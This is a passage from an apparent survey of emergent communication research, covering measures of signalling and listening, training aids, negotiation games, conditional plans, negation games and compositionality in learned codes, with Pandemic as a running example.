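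With this sender and a Q-learning receiver, every run of the climbing game reached an optimal policy, in around 300 episodes. The method also did better than the alternatives on 1,000 random payoff tables with three states and another 1,000 with 32. It makes the sender use the whole channel whether or not doing so increases the reward. That helps when there is a symbol for each state, but with fewer symbols the sender would have to choose which differences between states to communicate.

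### Signalling without listening

A higher score is good evidence that a channel is useful, but it doesn't show what each agent contributes. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling from positive listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it sees or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour.

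Mutual information is one measure of positive signalling. For messages m and states s, it is

I(M; S) = Σ p(m, s) log₂ [p(m, s) / (p(m) p(s))],

where the sum covers every pair of message and state. A perfect code for two equally likely states gives 1 bit, and a sender that always sends a gives 0. The receiver doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same if it ignores every message.

Testing for positive listening requires an intervention. The experimenter replaces the message, keeps everything else the receiver sees the same, and checks whether the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. Lowe and colleagues call their version of this test the causal influence of communication.

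A test of whether one agent's messages affect another's actions should hold the rest of the situation fixed. Suppose one agent always announces its next move truthfully, and the other's best reply depends on payoffs that change every round. The second agent may always use the message to choose its best reply, yet over many rounds it will take each action equally often after each message. A simple correlation between messages and actions would then fail to detect that the second agent was using the messages.

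An agent's messages can predict its next act even when they can't influence its partner. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games with random payoffs, in which the agents' interests only partly coincided. In games where each agent had two acts, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next act was 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. But the figure was almost the same, at 0.198, for agents trained with their messages replaced by random ones before delivery.

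The intervention test confirmed that the receivers did not use the messages. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the games with two acts and 99.9% of those with eight.

The pattern arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its act and its message, so the two were related by accident. With separate networks, the figure for the two-act games fell to 0.028. The messages were also redundant, because both agents could see the payoffs and predict each other's acts from them about as well as from the messages.

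A researcher who only read the messages would have concluded that these agents were communicating. Cutting off the channel after training isn't a reliable test either, since the unfamiliar input alone may make a neural network perform worse.

### Getting the channel into use

Eccles and colleagues turned each of the two conditions into a bias used in training. The signalling bias rewards a sender for messages that vary between situations but are fairly predictable within each. The listening bias rewards a receiver for acting differently when it gets a message than when the message is blank. Each bias is meant only to give the other agent something to learn from. Neither favours a useful code, and most ways of reacting to messages are harmful at first.

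The first test was an addition task. The speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener saw another digit and had to name the sum. Without either bias, the agents did not learn to communicate in any of 50 runs and scored 0.1 out of 1, the same as a listener guessing the other digit. The listening bias alone produced useful communication in 88% of runs, and the signalling bias alone in 98%. With both biases, every run succeeded, and the average score was 0.98.

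The second task, Treasure Hunt, takes place in a set of tunnels. One agent can easily see which of four tunnels holds the treasure but can't reach it, while the other can reach it but would have to search. Eccles and colleagues counted a run as good if it scored more than 13, the best result in 50 runs without communication. The share of good runs rose from 28% with neither bias to 94% with both.

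Overriding the messages showed that the second agent responded to them. In a typical run, it took an average of 101 steps to reach a particular tunnel, but only 36 when the researchers kept sending it the symbol for that tunnel. But the code in that run was crude. The first agent went to the rightmost tunnel and reported whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other three.

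Bhatt and Buro later tried their inference-based sender on the same task. In their tests, it had 11 good runs out of 12, compared with 5 for their agents without any aid. The signalling bias succeeded in all 12 and earned a higher average reward than the inference-based sender.

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) removed most of the sender's learning problem by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. Each agent learned to compress what it saw into a short string of symbols, which it sent as its message. The messages therefore carried information before any agent had learned to use them, and only the listener had to learn from reward. To train the autoencoder with discrete symbols, they used a straight-through estimator, which rounds the message on the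 forward pass but ignores the rounding when it passes the gradient back.

The experiments tested the method on three tasks. In the image game, two agents had to tell each other which of ten kinds of picture they had seen. In the door game, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. In the search game, three agents looked for a goal on a grid. For the search game, the table gives the number of steps the agents took, so lower is better.

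| Training method | Image game, reward | Door game, reward | Search game, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Reward alone | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Reward with the biases of Eccles and colleagues | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder messages | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The autoencoder did best on every task, although its score of 0.348 out of 1 in the image game is still poor. When Lin and colleagues also used reward to train the sender's messages, results got worse in the image and door games and stayed about the same in the search game. All the agents had the same design, so it isn't clear how well the method would work in a team of agents with different designs.

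A more basic limit on richer communication is that these agents broadcast what they see and don't select what their partner needs. A partner could learn from a compressed view of a room that the red door is open, but the view wouldn't include a plan for what to do if the door turns out to be locked.

### How much shared interest agents need

All the training aids above assume that the sender has no reason to hide anything. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested agents that might have such a reason. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each had its own private values for the items. They took turns proposing a split until one accepted the other's latest offer. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

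In one version of the game, the agents could see each other's proposals. In another, the proposals stayed hidden and the agents could send only strings of arbitrary symbols. Self-interested agents each received the value of their own share, while "prosocial" agents each received the total value of both shares, which made the game cooperative.

Self-interested agents divided the items fairly when they could see proposals, but they failed to make use of the symbols. With symbols alone, they mostly repeated a single symbol and achieved 75% of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77% with no communication. Prosocial agents achieved 99% with symbols and 95% without.

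The gain was modest, but the prosocial agents' messages did carry information. A classifier could identify the second agent's private values from the messages 81% of the time, but the first agent's only 26% of the time, where chance was 20%. The second agent had become the speaker, and the first used what it learned to propose the best split.

Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. Noukhovitch and colleagues disagreed after failing to reproduce the result for self-interested agents with symbols. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything without communication, and adding symbols changed almost nothing.

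In one experiment, each agent had a simple way to show or hide its proposals. The second agent tended to show them, but the first learned to hide everything, which was in its interest because it earned less when proposals were visible. The lack of communication between them therefore didn't necessarily mean that they had failed to learn how to communicate.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed how the game ended, so that an agent had to accept an offer by making the same proposal, which was hard to do without information about the offer. Both agents did badly without communication, and self-interested agents learned to use the symbols and earned more with them.

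In a separate game, the researchers varied how much the agents' interests conflicted. The sender and receiver each wanted the receiver to choose a different point on a circle. The further apart the two points were, the less information the messages carried, and by 120 degrees they carried almost none. Agents can therefore learn to communicate when their interests are only partly shared, as long as both stand to gain from it.

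## When a conditional message is worth sending

Agents that benefit from a channel can use it for different kinds of message. A Pandemic player worried about the red disease might send a report, such as "red is spreading", which gives the listener a fact and leaves her to decide what to do. The player could instead send an instruction, such as "go to Bangkok", which names the action without the reason. A third option is a conditional plan, such as "if red spreads, go to Bangkok". The listener then won't know whether to go until she sees whether red spreads.

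People switch easily between conditional plans and simpler messages. Artificial agents that learn from reward have a reason to send conditional plans only if those plans earn the team more reward than simpler messages would. A result from the theory of teamwork implies that they often earn no more.

### Why an ideal team needs only reports

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011, first published in 2002), Pynadath and Tambe studied teams whose members share one reward. At each step, every agent observes part of the world, sends a message, reads the others' messages and then acts. Its policy has one rule for choosing messages and another for choosing actions, both based on everything it has seen and heard so far. Pynadath and Tambe proved that if messages are free and can describe a whole observation, no team can do better than one whose members always report exactly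 what they observe and then act on the reports as well as possible.

The proof also shows why Ann doesn't need to put conditions in her messages. Suppose she and Ben have a successful policy in which she sometimes sends conditional plans. Her rule might be to send "if red spreads, go to Bangkok" whenever she sees three red cubes on Ho Chi Minh City. Ben knows this rule, so if she only reports the three cubes, he can work out which plan she would have sent and follow it, including its condition. He could do the same with any other message, because Ann has to choose her messages by some rule from what she has seen and heard.

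Goldman and Zilberstein proved a similar result for messages that reduce the team's reward in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011, first published in 2004). If every message carries the same penalty and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state of the world, a language for exchanging observations is as good as any other. When penalties differ, a shorter message may be better, such as one of a robot's two coordinates or only its distance from a landmark.

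Goldman and Zilberstein also give an example of a conditional plan that needs no message. Two robots have to meet, and they have already agreed on one place if the sun is shining and another if it isn't. Both can see the weather, so each knows where to go. They also list some messages that are not observations, including instructions, which constrain what the receiver will do, and commitments, which constrain what the sender will do, but they leave studying these to later work.

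Free communication also makes it easier to find the best policy. In general, Pynadath and Tambe's problem is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. With free messages it becomes PSPACE-complete, the same difficulty as planning for one agent that sees only part of its world. If the team's pooled observations also reveal the full state of the world, a polynomial-time method exists. Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein (2006), in *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment*, note that planning for a team is equivalent to planning for a single agent when communication is free and mutually understood.

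### One program playing every role

Pandemic provides a practical example of this equivalence. Sfikas and Liapis (2021), in *Playing Against the Board*, built a single controller that plays all the roles and sees every hand. They simplified the game slightly by leaving out the special event cards and three of the roles.

At each decision, the controller starts with a plan from hand-written rules for the next few player turns. The plan consists of units such as "travel to this city and remove a cube". The controller tries the plan on several random shuffles of the hidden cards, changes parts of it at random, and keeps the new version if it does better. After 100 rounds, it carries out the first unit and plans again from the new position.

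The plans have no branches. If a plan sends a pawn to London to treat a disease and a simulated shuffle leaves no cubes there, the pawn still goes to London and wastes the action. The controller can do without conditional plans because it makes a new plan once it has seen the next cards, and all the pawns follow the new plan.

On ten of the easier starting positions, the controller won 40.6% of games, compared with 8.3% for the hand-written rules. It won 19.7% of random four-player games at the easy setting and about 1% at the hardest. Planning more than five player turns ahead made it worse, because it couldn't assess the risks well that far into the future. Planning therefore remains hard even when players don't need to communicate.

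The experiments also show where separate players would need to talk. To exchange a card, one player may have to wait in a city until another arrives on a later turn. If a random change to the plan sends the first player there but leaves the second player's turn unchanged, the first player's actions are wasted. Versions of the controller that changed more of the plan at once exchanged cards more often, and the best of them won 35.1% of games, versus 19.5% for the version that changed one turn at a time. Two separate players would have to agree on changes that a single controller can make to both turns by itself.

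Sfikas and Liapis argue that people play in much the same way, by making a plan for everyone and carrying it out or replanning. But people have to put that plan together by talking. For a team of people and programs, Sfikas and Liapis expected the main challenge to be an interface through which the program and the human players could each explain their plan and convince the other to follow it.

### Where reports are not enough

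Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without error before every action. If the channel closes before an event happens, nobody can report it, and the receiver's response has to depend on something the players settled earlier. They can settle it before the game, as the robots did with the weather, unless the right response depends on something that only the sender learns during play.

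If the sender won't be able to communicate later, she has to pass on what she knows while she still can. A report of what she sees may be enough if the receiver can work out from it how to respond to each event. If he can't, a plan that tells him how to respond is better. A plan may also be shorter. A sender who sees one of a million equally likely maps needs about 20 bits to identify it, but if each map calls for one of only 64 plans, she can send the plan in 6 bits.

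A conditional message can also help when players don't know each other's policies. Pynadath and Tambe assume that the whole team knows the same model of the task, and their proof also requires each agent to know how the others choose their messages and actions. Suppose instead that two strangers can each reach Bangkok or Lima, and an outbreak would endanger both cities. They succeed only if they go to different cities. Both will see the outbreak, but they can't speak after it. If each picks a city at random, they split up half the time, but they can split up every time if one of them has said beforehand, "if there's an outbreak, I'll take Bangkok".

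That message is a commitment and contains no observation. It would be useless to a pair who had always divided the cities that way. Agents trained through self-play are such a pair, since they can adapt to each other's habits over thousands of rounds. Their codes may be so narrow partly because training removes much of the uncertainty that people need to talk about.

Goldman and colleagues consider agents that have policies but don't share a language. Each agent keeps probabilities for what its partner's messages mean and updates them as the two work together. Goldman and colleagues mention NASA's Climate Orbiter, where reports worked badly even though everyone had the same goal. It crashed because one design team used metric units and another used imperial ones.

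The effort of planning also matters, and the equivalence result leaves it out because it describes what an ideal planner could achieve. In this framework, it is pointless to tell a teammate what follows from facts she already has, because she has already worked it out, whereas people usually haven't.

In Pandemic, most of the information is public and no player knows the order of the two decks (Sfikas and Liapis, 2020, *Collaborative Agent Gameplay in the Pandemic Board Game*). Talk is useful there because players can share their reasoning. When John argued that the group had to deal with Ho Chi Minh City at once, he was pointing out the consequences of a position that Aaron could also see. Much of the students' conditional talk shared reasoning in this way.

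An artificial agent that has to decide quickly could also gain a lot from a slower partner's plan, even when both see the same board. With its smallest computing budget, the 2021 controller took 0.09 seconds per decision and won 11.7% of games on the ten chosen positions. With its largest, it took 2.96 seconds and won 52.6%.

Referential games, by contrast, reward agents only for sharing what the sender sees. The receiver chooses as soon as the message arrives, so there is no later event for an "if" to refer to. If agents trained on such games don't develop conditional messages, that is very weak evidence that they are unable to.

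### Sixty-four plans

Suppose that red, blue or yellow is about to spread, and that the receiver will then have to go to one of four cities. A complete plan sent in advance names a city for each of the three events, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible plans. If all of them are equally likely to be right, the sender needs log₂ 64 = 6 bits to specify one.

If she can wait until the event has happened, she only has to name one of the four cities, which takes at most 2 bits. She saves 4 bits because she no longer has to cover the two events that didn't happen. The saving grows with the number of possible events. With ten, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 plans, which take 20 bits to tell apart, but naming the city afterwards still takes at most 2.

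The table assumes that the three events are equally likely, that only the sender knows which plan is right, and that both players see the event.

| When the sender can speak | Bits available | Best chance of reaching the right city |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 25% |
| Before the event | 2 | 56% |
| Before the event | 6 | 100% |
| After the event | 2 | 100% |

With 2 bits in advance, the sender has four signals, which she can use to name the city that is right for the most events. Of the 64 plans, 4 have the same city for all three events, 36 have the same city for exactly two, and 24 have a different city for each. The receiver is therefore right with probability (4 × 3 + 36 × 2 + 24 × 1) / (64 × 3) = 108/192, or about 56%. No other way of using four signals does better.

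The sender gets the same score, though, if each signal stands for a fixed conditional plan, as long as no two of the four plans send the receiver to the same city after the same event. There are 24 × 24 = 576 such sets, and only one consists entirely of instructions like "go to Bangkok whatever happens". Agents that learned a separate response to each combination of signal and event would have no reason to prefer that set. They could easily end up with signals that had conditional content but no part that meant "if".

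If the sender does have 6 bits, the form of the code affects learning. A code made of clauses needs only seven words and a way to pair them, instead of 64 separate signals. A full plan might be "red Bangkok, blue Lima, yellow Cairo".

Even this code has more words than it needs. If the players always put the events in the same order, they can drop the words for events and send only "Bangkok, Lima, Cairo". Such a code can express all 64 plans with three symbols from a vocabulary of four.

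Event words become useful when the sender wants to change only part of a plan. Suppose the receiver already has a complete plan with one wrong city. Any of the three events might need changing to one of three other cities, so there are nine possible corrections. The sender can make any of them with two words, such as "yellow Bangkok". People often talk this way in Pandemic, where a warning usually concerns one or two cities and players assume the rest of the plan stands.

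The receiver also has to interpret a message part by part, and the usual models don't ensure this. According to *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, receivers in standard signalling games learn a separate response to each whole message, so if they lose one part, they also lose the information in the other. A person who made out only "red Bangkok" would still know what to do if red spread, but such a receiver would not. LaCroix (2025) argues in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* that combining signals is therefore not enough to make a code compositional.

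*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* proposes two receivers that avoid the problem. One learns only from the separate parts of a message, and the other from all available information, including the parts. The paper also discusses an earlier model by Michael Franke in which success with one signal also strengthens the use of similar signals in similar states.

### How logical words evolve

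Researchers have used signalling games to study how logical words, especially "not", might arise. "Not" is simpler than "if" because it changes the meaning of one expression, while "if" connects two.

*Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts, 2020) describes and extends a negation game that Shane Steinert-Threlkeld designed in 2016. Every state in the game has an opposite, just as safety is the opposite of danger. With eight states, the agents have four ordinary symbols and a symbol for "not". To signal a state that has no symbol of its own, the sender can send "not" followed by the symbol for the opposite state. The receiver identifies the state that the ordinary symbol stands for and chooses its opposite.

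In the basic game, the designer gives both agents the list of opposites, the symbol for "not" and the rule for applying it. The agents learn what the ordinary symbols mean and when to use "not". Without negation, they could succeed at most half the time. With it, their success rate after 10,000 rounds of urn learning ranged from 85% with four states to 61% with sixteen.

Todd and colleagues removed some of this help. In their Learned Negation Game, the agents could still perform the "not" operation but had to agree on a symbol for it. In the Combined Negation Game, they also had to choose whether that symbol meant "not", had an ordinary meaning or meant nothing. The agents played in groups of two or five, with eight or sixteen states. For these two games, the table gives the range of each group's best success rate during training, averaged over ten runs.

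| Game | What the designer supplied | What the agents had to learn | Urn learners | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The operation, its symbol and the message format | Ordinary symbols and when to use "not" | 61–85% | – |
| Learned | The operation and the message format | The above, and which symbol means "not" | 84–94% | 76–87% |
| Combined | The operation as one of three options, and the message format | The above, and whether to use the operation | 67–84% | 57–81% |

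The basic game had only one sender and one receiver and used a different training schedule, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

The results for the Learned Negation Game are good evidence that agents can agree on a word for an operation they already have, but the lowest scores in the Combined game are much weaker evidence. Groups of five neural networks averaged 56.7% with sixteen states, about the same as the 56.3% (9/16) they could get without negation by using the ninth symbol as an ordinary one and having each symbol stand for one state. However, the best of the ten runs reached 83.8%, so some groups clearly learned to use negation.

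In other models, the agents carry out a logical operation together and no symbol stands for it. In *Using Logic to Evolve More Logic* (LaCroix, 2019), a sender sees whether a statement is true and sends one of two signals, and both agents are rewarded if the receiver gives the opposite truth value. Urn learners averaged a 70% success rate over their first 100 rounds and more than 99% over a million. The two agents together perform negation, but neither signal means "not". As LaCroix points out, this is just the smallest signalling game with the two acts relabelled.

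LaCroix also studies NAND, or "not both", which is false only when both inputs are true. Two senders each see one input, and the receiver has to give the result. Barrett and Skyrms (2017), in *Self-assembling Games*, had argued that agents may acquire such abilities faster by reusing a rule learned in another setting. LaCroix shows how agents could instead build NAND by combining simpler, one-input operations. In all these games, the designer's payoffs specify the logical rule, and the agents develop a way to follow it together.

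Every truth-functional connective can be built from NAND, including the simplest logical version of "if". The statement "if p then q" becomes p NAND (q NAND q), which is false only when p is true and q is false. Agents that could combine NAND operations freely could therefore compute whether such a statement was true. That still wouldn't give them a conditional plan, which tells the receiver what to do and isn't true or false.

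Human languages don't seem to favour NAND either. Sbardolini's *Assertion, Rejection, and Semantic Universals* observes that English has simple words for "and", "or" and "nor" but none for NAND. Carcassi and Sbardolini's *Assertion, Denial, and the Evolution of Boolean Operators* (2022) treats such words as procedures for accepting or rejecting information in a conversation. By their measure, the operators that languages have are conceptually simpler than the others. Their model of language evolution also selects the sets of words that occur in real languages, because those sets make precise information less complicated to express.

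*The Evolution of Denial* (2024) proposes that "not" arose because speakers wanted to share information, had a limited vocabulary and faced social penalties for using synonyms, which led them to use an existing expression for denial. This explanation assumes a conversation in which people already make and reject claims, so denial of this kind can't occur in a game where the receiver can't answer back.

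### A test for conditional content

In the negation and NAND games, the receiver acts as soon as it has the message. These models therefore don't show agents telling each other what to do if something happens later. The example with 64 plans suggests an experiment that could:

1. The sender sees private information that determines which of four cities will be right after each of three events.
2. It sends a message, and the channel closes.
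3. One of the events happens, and the receiver sees it.
4. The receiver chooses a city, and both agents are rewarded if it is the right one.

The agents would have to develop the code themselves, so an "if" that the designer wrote into the language wouldn't count. After training, the experimenter could replay a message while changing the event, then keep the event fixed and change the message. This extends the intervention that Lowe and colleagues used to test whether receivers were listening. If one message sends the receiver to Bangkok after red and to Lima after blue, and another message reverses this, the messages select conditional plans.

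However, the sender could achieve the same effect with a report, describing what it has seen and leaving the receiver to work out the plan. An experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of message by giving the sender many different views that call for the same plan. If the sender uses one message for all of them, the message depends on the plan, but if it uses a different message for each view, it is reporting what it sees. The sender may also do some of both, especially if the channel has room for more detail than the receiver needs.

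The experimenter would also have to check whether the signals have meaningful parts, since the agents could memorise a separate signal for each of the 64 plans. One way is to keep some plans out of training and test the agents on them afterwards. Four well-chosen plans contain all twelve combinations of an event and a city, although the agents would probably need more examples to learn the code. The agents should manage the new plans if they learned to combine clauses, but do poorly if they memorised whole plans.

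Changing one part of a message would give more direct evidence. If the experimenter replaces "Bangkok" with "Lima" in the clause about red, the receiver should change its destination after red and keep its destinations after blue and yellow. The test would also work on a code that relied on word order and had no words for events.

The experimenter could test whether the agents had something like a general "if" by adding a fourth event, black, and first letting them learn a word for it from ordinary reports. The sender would then have to include black in a plan for the first time. If the receiver understood "black Bangkok" without further training, the agents would be using the same word both to report an event and to plan for it.

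As a control, another group could play the same game with a channel that stayed open after the event. If each symbol carried a small penalty, those agents should learn to wait and name a single city. If conditional messages appeared only when the channel closed before the event, that would be good evidence that the need to plan ahead had produced them.

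## How learned codes compare with human language

A Pandemic player can say "if yellow spreads, fly to Lima" even if nobody at the table has ever combined those words. A code with a separate signal for every meaning doesn't allow this, so most research comparing learned codes with human language has looked for parts that agents can reuse.

### Measuring whether a code has parts

The usual measure of whether a code is built from parts is topographic similarity. In such a code, similar meanings should get similar messages, just as "red circle" resembles "red square". For every pair of meanings, researchers count the attributes in which the two differ and the edits (inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol) needed to turn one meaning's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances. It is 1 if both sets rank the pairs in the same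 order, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if similar meanings tend to get dissimilar messages.

Suppose the meanings are red or blue circles and squares. An orderly code uses aa for red circle, ab for red square, ba for blue circle and bb for blue square. A swapped code exchanges the messages for the two squares, so red square is bb and blue square is ab.

| Pair of meanings | Attributes that differ | Edits, orderly code | Edits, swapped code |
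|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The orderly code scores 1 because its distances match the distances in meaning exactly. For the swapped code, we first convert the distances to ranks. In each column, the four 1s share rank 2.5 and the two 2s share rank 5.5. The average rank is 3.5, so the 1s are 1 below it and the 2s are 2 above it. Multiplying the two columns' differences for each pair and adding the products gives −6. The squared differences in each column add up to 12, so the correlation is −6/12 = −0.5.

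The swapped code is more orderly than its score suggests. Its second letter always gives the shape. Its first letter gives the colour, but its meaning depends on the shape, so *a* means red for a circle and blue for a square. A person could learn this rule quickly. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, proposed a measure that gives some credit for such patterns. For each position in the message, it measures how much more the symbol reveals about one attribute than about any other. The orderly code scores 1 and the swapped code scores 0.5.

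In tiny worlds, a code can also easily get a high score by chance. There are 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects. Eight of them have a topographic similarity of 1 and the other sixteen score −0.5, so a code chosen at random has a one in three chance of a perfect score.

### Limits that force agents to use parts

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested what it takes for agents to develop messages with meaningful parts. Each of 64 objects had one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. One agent, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, couldn't see it but had to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Only the questioner was told which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The researchers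 trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

When both agents had 64 symbols, they got every training object right but reported both attributes correctly for only 25.6% of new objects. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to send a sort of serial number for the object, and the agents had not agreed on serial numbers for new objects.

Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, as a person might for three attributes with twelve values in total. The result was still only 38.5%. The questioner identified the whole task with its first symbol, and the answerer spread the answer over both replies, so the second reply had no meaning of its own.

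Finally, they cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. With no record of which round it was in, it had to treat the same question the same way each time. The agents now used one question symbol for each attribute and a consistent answer for each value, and they got 74.4% of the new objects right. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers to the right questions.

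The experiment changed the vocabulary and the memory together, but the loss of memory probably mattered more. An answerer that remembered the first round could still have made 4 × 4 = 16 combinations from two replies, enough to give every pair of values its own. The code developed parts once the designers had removed nearly every other way to succeed, and to do that they had to know in advance which parts it should have.

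### Codes that cope with new objects without clear parts

With 64 objects, agents can memorise the ones they see in training. Chaabouni and colleagues tried much larger worlds, in which objects had two to four attributes with between 4 and 100 values each. The receiver had to reconstruct the whole object from the message. The researchers kept 10% of the combinations out of training, so agents that had seen blue triangles and red circles might see a blue circle only in the test.

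Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of possible objects (a rank correlation of 0.86) and was almost perfect in the largest worlds. The agents needed no special limits on their memory, but the channel had to allow, on average, about six times as many messages as there were objects.

Yet the codes that worked best for new objects were not the ones with the clearest parts. In one setting with 10,000 objects, codes with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether accuracy was linked to three measures of compositionality in 141 settings, and found a statistically significant link in only four. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they normally ran each setting only ten times, so only a correlation of about 0.8 or higher would have passed their test.

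Agents can communicate successfully even when the symbols in their messages don't each have a separate, unambiguous meaning. In one learned code, agents used three-symbol messages to describe objects with two attributes. The last symbol mostly identified one attribute and the middle symbol mostly identified the other. When the researchers kept only the last symbol in place and shuffled the others between messages, the receiver still got the last symbol's attribute right 89% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but keeping it in place along with the last symbol raised that figure to 100%, because it settled the cases in which the last symbol was ambiguous. Similarly, in human languages, the rest of a phrase can show which sense of a word the speaker means.

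New receivers tended to learn a code faster when it was more compositional, meaning that its messages had clear parts. Chaabouni and colleagues froze senders whose codes already worked for new objects and trained new receivers to understand them. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers like the original ones and 0.35 for receivers with a different kind of network.

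Other researchers had reached similar conclusions about generalisation using codes they wrote by hand. According to *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022), which reviews this work, agents sometimes did better with a non-compositional code.

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, offered an explanation for the missing link. They showed that the error that agents minimise in a reconstruction game has two components:

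error = H(X | M) + average over messages of D(ideal listener ‖ actual listener).

H(X | M) is how uncertain an ideal listener, who knows the sender's habits perfectly, is about the object X after reading the message M. It is zero if every message refers to only one object. D measures how far the actual listener's guesses are from the ideal listener's.

In their experiment, objects had six attributes with ten values each, a million objects in all, and the agents trained on 4,000 of them. The uncertainty term soon fell close to zero for both new and familiar objects, so the sender was giving new objects distinct messages. The problem was the listener, whose guesses kept improving for familiar objects but got worse for new ones. The sender was adapting its code to a listener that had overfitted to the training set.

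Rita and colleagues therefore replaced the listener after every change to the sender, training each replacement only until it began to overfit. To compare the codes fairly, they taught each one to a fresh listener and measured the share of a new object's attributes it got right. That share rose from 0.58 with ordinary training to 0.95, and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39. Standard methods of limiting overfitting, which take much less computation, raised the share to 0.87.

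When the researchers varied how long the listener trained, more compositional codes also generalised better. Ordinary training had produced only badly overfitted codes with similar scores, which may be why Chaabouni and colleagues saw no link. With photographs of celebrity faces, the new method raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.69 on the smallest training set, but codes that generalised better did not have higher topographic similarity. Photographs have no neat list of attributes, so the measure may miss whatever structure those codes have.

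These results suggest that unsystematic codes are not an inherent product of neural networks. But 0.39 is far below the orderly code's score of 1. And a listener that gets each of six attributes right 95% of the time, with independent errors, reconstructs the whole object only about 74% of the time.

### Long messages that carry little

Human languages are economical in that common words, such as "the" and "go", are short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether artificial agents would develop the same pattern. The sender had to identify one of 1,000 inputs. The most common input appeared 13% of the time, and the rarest appeared a thousandth as often.

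When messages could have up to 30 symbols, the agents used all 30 for the most common inputs, whereas people tend to use shorter words for more common things. No input needed more than three symbols, because the alphabet had 40, one of which marked the end of a message.

Training did not penalize long messages, and the receiver could tell them apart more easily. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the sender began to use shorter messages for common inputs. People also prefer longer messages in experiments where length takes no extra effort. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of such comparisons, reports that agents follow Zipf's law once researchers build human-like preferences for efficiency into them. This difference between people and machines therefore seems to come mostly from the effort of speaking.

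A long message may carry little information. Identifying one of 1,000 inputs takes at most 10 bits, while a 30-symbol message can carry about 150 bits if each symbol carries about 5. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that under common training methods, messages carry nearly as little information about the input as the task allows. Giving agents a larger channel therefore won't make them communicate more than the game rewards them for.

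### From single objects to categories and rules

A designer can reward richer messages by having agents describe categories. The experiments in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* used 312 concepts made from colours, shapes and the operators "and", "or" and "not", such as "blue or rectangle". A teacher saw examples of a concept and sent a student a message of up to five symbols. The student then had to sort pictures by whether they fitted the concept. In the hardest version, the teacher and student saw different pictures.

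Pairs that only had to name single objects were 98% accurate on unseen combinations of shape and colour, but they used many different messages for the same kind of object. Their code scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match between messages and concepts. Pairs in the hardest version sorted only 75% of pictures correctly for unseen concepts, where guessing would give 50%, but their code scored 0.66. For "red triangle", the teacher nearly always sent the same sequence. Agents that have to describe a category can't rely on accidental features of one picture.

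The researchers also looked for something like the words "and" and "or" in the agents' messages. They trained a separate model to take the messages for two concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", and produce a message for the combination, then tested it on combinations it had not seen. Students from the hardest version sorted 70% of pictures correctly with the model's messages, 84% with the teacher's own messages, and 56% with the teacher's message for the most similar concept.

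The code combined concepts in some regular way, but not one that a person would easily recognise. The message for "yellow and triangle" used symbols from the messages for both words, while the message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" but none from "triangle". This is better evidence of logical structure than high topographic similarity would be, because a listener had to interpret the invented messages correctly.

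Agents can also communicate rules, such as "the number of items in a series keeps increasing." In *Emergent Communication for Rules Reasoning* (2023), agents scored about 0.92 on new combinations of rules they had met in training, but only about 0.58 when they had to apply a rule learned for one attribute, such as number, to another, such as size. They scored about 0.46 on the hardest level.

A Pandemic player who says that every city with three cubes needs treatment is giving her teammates a rule they can apply on later turns. The timing of messages may encourage agents to communicate in this more general way. Unger and Bruni (2020), in *Generalizing Emergent Communication*, had a sender guide a receiver through a grid world and found that longer gaps between messages led to more abstract meanings. A sender that can speak at every step only needs to say "left" or "right", but one that has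 to wait several steps needs a message that will still be useful after the receiver has moved.

### Time and other "hallmarks" of language

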